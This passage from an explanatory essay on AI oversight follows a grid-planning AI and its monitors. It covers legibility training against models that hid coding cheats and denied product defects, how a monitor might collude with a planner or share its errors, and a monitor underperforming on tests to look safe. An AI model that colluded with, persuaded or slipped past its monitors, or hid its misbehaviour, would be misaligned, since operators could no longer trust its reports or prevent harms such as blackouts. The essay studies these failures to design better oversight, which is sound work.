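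A model could raise this score by inventing a private code, in which a harmless phrase at the start of the reasoning means "choose schedule 11". To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model when the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs. The model can still write different reasoning. The reward doesn't include any monitor's verdict, so the training doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor.

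They tested the method on models whose reasoning they had deliberately degraded. In one test, GPT-OSS-120B had learned to write shorter reasoning, which lowered its combined legibility and coverage score on science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

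In two other tests, models had learned to misbehave and leave signs of it out of their reasoning. One cheated on coding tasks, and the other denied product defects to customers.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding runs with cheating | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating runs the monitor flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other coding runs the monitor flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Defect cases in which the model denied the defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
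| Denials the monitor flagged | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying the rate of misbehaviour by the rate at which the monitor missed it gives the share of all cases with undetected misbehaviour. For coding, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of runs to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less, since the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheating. For product defects, undetected denials fell from about 34% of cases to about 2%, and better detection contributed much more than it did for coding.

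Anwar and colleagues also trained models whose reasoning had not been degraded. They then had monitors read part of a model's reasoning and predict whether its response would be safe. With GPT-4.1 nano as the monitor, the training raised balanced accuracy from 60.5% to 70.2% on one safety test and by three to five points on two others. The method can therefore help a small monitor, although 70% is still a weak basis for approving a maintenance schedule.

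All these tests used controlled settings. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would extend to failures that arise naturally in stronger agents, or survive further training. They also acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its reasoning to evade monitoring.

Reasoning can also predict an output without revealing why the model chose it. Code has many details, so reasoning that predicts it well has to describe much of what the code will do. But the grid planner outputs only a number, so a one-sided argument for schedule 11 predicts "11" almost perfectly. This reward therefore does little to encourage the planner to mention the overload in week nine.

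## Collusion and shared errors between model and monitor

Clearer explanations protect the operator only if the monitor detects the problem and reports it. Suppose schedule 11 will black out a region in week nine, and the monitor still returns "accept". It may have believed a convincing argument, which is persuasion. It may have made the same mistake as the planner, for instance because both models learned the same outdated figure for an old transformer's load limit, which is a shared error. Or it may have detected the overload and accepted the schedule anyway because it cooperates with the planner, which is collusion. These problems need different remedies, but the staff see "11, accept" in all three cases.

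| | Persuasion | Shared error | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the monitor know the schedule is bad? | No | No | Yes |
| Do tests with planted faults reveal the problem? | Yes, if the faults come with good explanations | Yes, if the tests include that kind of fault | Not reliably, because the monitor can behave well in tests |
| What does a more capable monitor change? | It is usually harder to persuade | It may share more of the planner's mistakes | It is better able to collude |
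| What helps? | Data the planner did not supply | A monitor or data source that makes different mistakes | Taking away the means or the motive |

### What collusion requires

To collude with the planner, the monitor must have the same goal or predict that it will get something in return. A copy of the planner would probably meet this condition, since it has the same goals. A small model whose training rewarded only accurate verdicts has less reason to collude, provided the training worked.

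To collude, the monitor must also recognise the planner's work. A monitor that passed everything would soon fail a test with planted faults, so to collude for long it has to tell real cases from tests. Finally, the planner and monitor need a way to coordinate on which bad schedules to pass. They can exchange messages, or each can predict what the other will do, like the copies of a prover that withhold solutions.

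Sending explanations only to the monitor makes it easier for the model and monitor to recognize each other and coordinate. The 2,000-token rationale can carry thousands of times as many bits to the monitor as the schedule number alone. That leaves plenty of room for signs of which model wrote it and of that model's goals, and the engineers who might have noticed something odd no longer read it.

The operator can keep the return link from the monitor to the planner narrow. A monitor that only accepts or rejects sends at most one bit, and the planner receives it only if the operator passes the verdict on. If the operator also resets both models after each query and withholds past verdicts from the planner, the two models will find it hard to build up an arrangement over several seasons. Letting the monitor question the planner improves detection but widens the return link. If the monitor must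 choose from a fixed list of 20 questions, each one carries at most about 4.3 bits.

The operator can also limit what the planner communicates to the monitor by having an independent model restate the planner's rationale as a list of claims to check. This removes much of what the planner could convey through its choice of words. Like any summary, the list may also lose some of what makes raw reasoning informative.

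### Whether different AIs would collude

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether AIs with different goals would cooperate against people. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people can readily avoid collusion among question-answering systems, even superintelligent ones. In a later post, he rejected the view that several such systems "would inevitably collude and act as one". He claims only that some arrangements of AI systems prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails to prevent it does not refute him.

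*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts the argument from the 2019 report, lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite conditions that disrupt it. A single planner with a single weak monitor meets some conditions from each list.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Disrupts collusion | One planner, one weak monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Only two |
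| Effect of a defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion has to be complete | A defecting monitor ends the collusion, but no other system can |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Depends on the monitor's origin and training |
| Communication | Free | Limited | Wide towards the monitor, narrow in return |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Single, with little visible | Close to single, if the operator resets both models and hides past verdicts |
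| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared | Both may have read about such designs in training |

Drexler has in mind systems with many competing proposers and critics, where any one critic might expose a deception. An operator could partly imitate this by using five monitors from different developers and letting any one block a schedule. If each wrongly rejected 10% of good schedules, independently of the others, the five together would reject 41% of them.

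Yudkowsky takes the opposite view. He argues that if a group of AIs far cleverer than people would all do better by cooperating, people should not expect to find a setup that prevents it. In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants staples, while another checks the design and secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it has a motive to approve a design that kills everyone.

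Such AIs might not need to communicate to collude. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that some ways of reasoning are better than others, so all superintelligences would come to use them. Each could then predict the others by looking at its own reasoning.

In a direct argument with Yudkowsky about this, Drexler replied that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to produce a formal proof. He accepted that if people could build two AIs with exactly opposite goals, at least one might have an incentive to betray the other. But he thought building them would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training gives.

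A weak monitor is largely outside Yudkowsky's argument. The deal in his example works only if the checker can verify the designer's commitment, which he says human-level intelligences cannot do. A monitor that cannot verify what the planner will do is in the same position as the staff. The planner might still make it a promise in the rationale, but if the monitor believed the promise without being able to check it, the problem would be persuasion. Yudkowsky has also said he could believe that people might get relatively weak AIs not to cooperate with one another, though he doubted that such systems would be useful enough to matter.

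Drexler's argument gives this design only limited support because it relies on a large number of AI systems and on diversity among them, and two models from one developer provide little of either. That leaves the monitor's limited ability as the main protection against collusion, and this protection will weaken as operators upgrade their monitors to keep up with better planners. A monitor can become capable enough for the kind of deal Yudkowsky describes while still being far less capable than the planner.

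### How often models make the same mistakes

A model and its monitor can make the same errors without any motive to collude. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the second (about 13% expected by chance). More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed the same legal question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

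A monitor that shares the planner's misconception will tend to accept the resulting answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. They measured similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Their version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability a model gives to each option.

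Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the relationship was weaker (0.35 to 0.65) but still significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

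Using the planner to check itself is the extreme case of this similarity. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something with a given property, such as an explanation with a flaw, and then judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves more often were also more likely to repeat physician-confirmed medical mistakes. Ten models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as evidence that it is right.

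#### What a second monitor adds

Suppose two monitors each miss a share p of the bad schedules, and let r be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

The first term is the overlap that chance would produce. The second is the extra overlap from correlation, which is r times p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If each monitor misses 10% of bad schedules (p = 0.1), 1% get past both when their errors are independent and 5.5% when r = 0.5. At that correlation, the second monitor catches 45% of the bad schedules the first misses, instead of 90%.

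Three recent studies measured r for models acting as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two replies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data for online shops. The last column applies their correlations to two monitors that each miss 10% of bad schedules.

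| Judges compared | Error correlation | Share both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Same model family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Different model families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| A frontier model and a small open-weight model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% |

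The last row is good news for weak monitors. For two judges with different error rates p₁ and p₂, the shared error becomes

p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose a planner chooses the worse of two schedules 8% of the time, about the average error rate of the three frontier models in the first row. A monitor with the same error rate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the planner's, would agree with about 60% of those wrong choices. A small monitor that is wrong 34% of the time, as the open-weight models were, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with the planner's, would agree with about 45%. The less accurate monitor would therefore stop more of the planner's bad choices.

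The weaker monitor would also reject about a third of the planner's good choices, compared with about 4% for the stronger monitor. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. The calculation also leaves out persuasion, since the judges never read a planner's argument for its choice. Weak monitors tend to accept more wrong answers after seeing an explanation, which could cancel their advantage.

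#### Panels of monitors

Adding more monitors brings less than their number suggests. A panel of n judges with average error correlation r is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli's nine judges come to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

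The average correlation between models' errors can understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 15 leading models whose errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.46. A standard statistical model predicted from that figure that all 15 would fail together on 0.11% of questions, but they did so on 3.3%, thirty times as often. An operator therefore cannot use pairwise correlations alone to work out how often all the monitors in a large panel will fail together.

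How the operator combines the verdicts matters too. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Giving each monitor a veto would catch errors that only one monitor detects, but any monitor's false alarm would also trigger a veto.

#### Correlations depend on the task

The case for schedule 11 includes predictions, such as when a new data centre will open, and models' errors seem especially similar in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Asking a second model about the data centre would therefore tell the operator much less than asking a second person.

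The correlation between the same two model families can differ greatly from one study to another. Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74 in that forecasting study. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated from what each of 62 tasks required. It found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while several other leading models averaged 0.90 with one another. The studies used different measures and may have used different model versions, but the gap is too large for an operator to assume that one figure applies everywhere.

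The operator should instead measure its own planner and monitor on grid problems with known answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable method. Each model answers every question five times, and the researchers pair up the answers. Among the pairs in which at least one model is wrong, they count how often both give the same wrong answer.

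This would measure only unintentional errors. A hostile planner can recommend a bad schedule like schedule 11 on purpose, and it can look for faults that the monitor is likely to miss. It may find them more easily if the monitor resembles it. Kirchner and colleagues suspected this of their prover and verifier, which were the same size.

### Trust against competence

An operator may have to choose between a monitor that is less likely to collude and one that is better at finding faults. Suppose monitor A colludes with probability 0.1% and otherwise misses 30% of bad schedules. Monitor B colludes with probability 5% and otherwise misses only 5%. If c is the chance of collusion and m the share missed without it, the chance that n bad schedules all get through is

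c + (1 − c)·mⁿ.

| Bad schedules sent | A detects none | B detects none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

For a single bad schedule, B is much safer, and it would remain safer unless its chance of colluding reached about 26%. With three or more bad schedules, A is more likely than B to detect at least one, because an honest monitor gets a new chance with each schedule, while a colluding one lets them all through.

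One detection is enough only if the operator can undo the damage or stop the planner in time. If the operator shuts the planner down at the first detection, an average of 0.44 out of ten bad schedules would reach the grid under A and 0.55 under B. A's average is lower only from the eighth bad schedule onward. The first bad schedule gets past A 30.1% of the time and past B 9.8% of the time, so an operator that cannot tolerate one blackout should prefer B.

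The calculation assumes that a monitor either colludes every time or never does, and that an honest monitor's misses are independent. The second assumption is doubtful, because if A doesn't understand how old transformers age, the planner could exploit this in all ten schedules. A 5% chance that one such gap in A's knowledge affects all ten would eliminate A's advantage. The operator must also treat a rejection as a reason to investigate, which is harder if the monitor often rejects good schedules.

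Requiring both monitors to accept a schedule partly avoids having to choose between them. If they fail independently, a given bad schedule gets through 2.9% of the time. If an honest A misses every bad schedule that an honest B misses, the figure rises to about 6.3%. That is still better than B alone, because A usually remains honest when B colludes. But the two monitors together also reject more good schedules.

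Tests can provide the miss rates in this example, but nobody knows how to measure the chances of collusion. The operator has to judge those chances, 0.1% and 5%, from its reasons for trusting each monitor.

### Grounds for trusting a monitor

The most common reason to expect a monitor not to collude is its limited ability. A monitor that cannot plan well, model the AI it monitors or verify that AI's commitments has trouble colluding even if it is inclined to. But the same limits make the monitor easier to persuade. Operators also infer ability from tests, and a monitor that deliberately underperformed on them would look safer than it is.

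A monitor from another developer should be less likely to share the planner's goals, or to predict the planner's choices by considering what it would do itself. The studies of shared errors did not test this, because their models had no occasion to collude. Their results are mixed on whether models from separate origins share fewer errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges was 0.34 across families and 0.53 within a family. But Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies shared errors about as much as three of Google's Gemini models did with one another (0.42 against 0.40). A difference in ability lowered the correlation far more than a difference in company.

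OpenAI uses GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Sol is neither weak enough nor separate enough in origin to give much reassurance that the two models won't collude or make the same errors. This matters less in a test of how much Astra's reasoning reveals than it would if an operator relied on Sol to stop a hostile Astra.

Tests give good evidence of a monitor's competence but much weaker evidence of its loyalty. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 5% chance that a monitor would collude, and the monitor then passes every test. If a colluding monitor would always behave well in tests, the chance is still 5%. If the tests would expose half of colluding monitors, and honest ones always pass, the chance falls to about 2.6%. Tests are more informative when the monitor cannot distinguish them from real work, so the operator could make them by changing a single fact in each of the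 planner's old rationales.

A fixed program offers the strongest protection against collusion. A power-flow simulator has no goals, and engineers can inspect its code. The operator still has to know who wrote that code, because a planner that wrote the simulator could influence its own check. An independently written simulator can still share the planner's errors. If both use a load forecast that omits the new data centre, the simulator will pass schedule 11 for the same reason the planner chose it. A forecast from another source would then help more than a second monitor.
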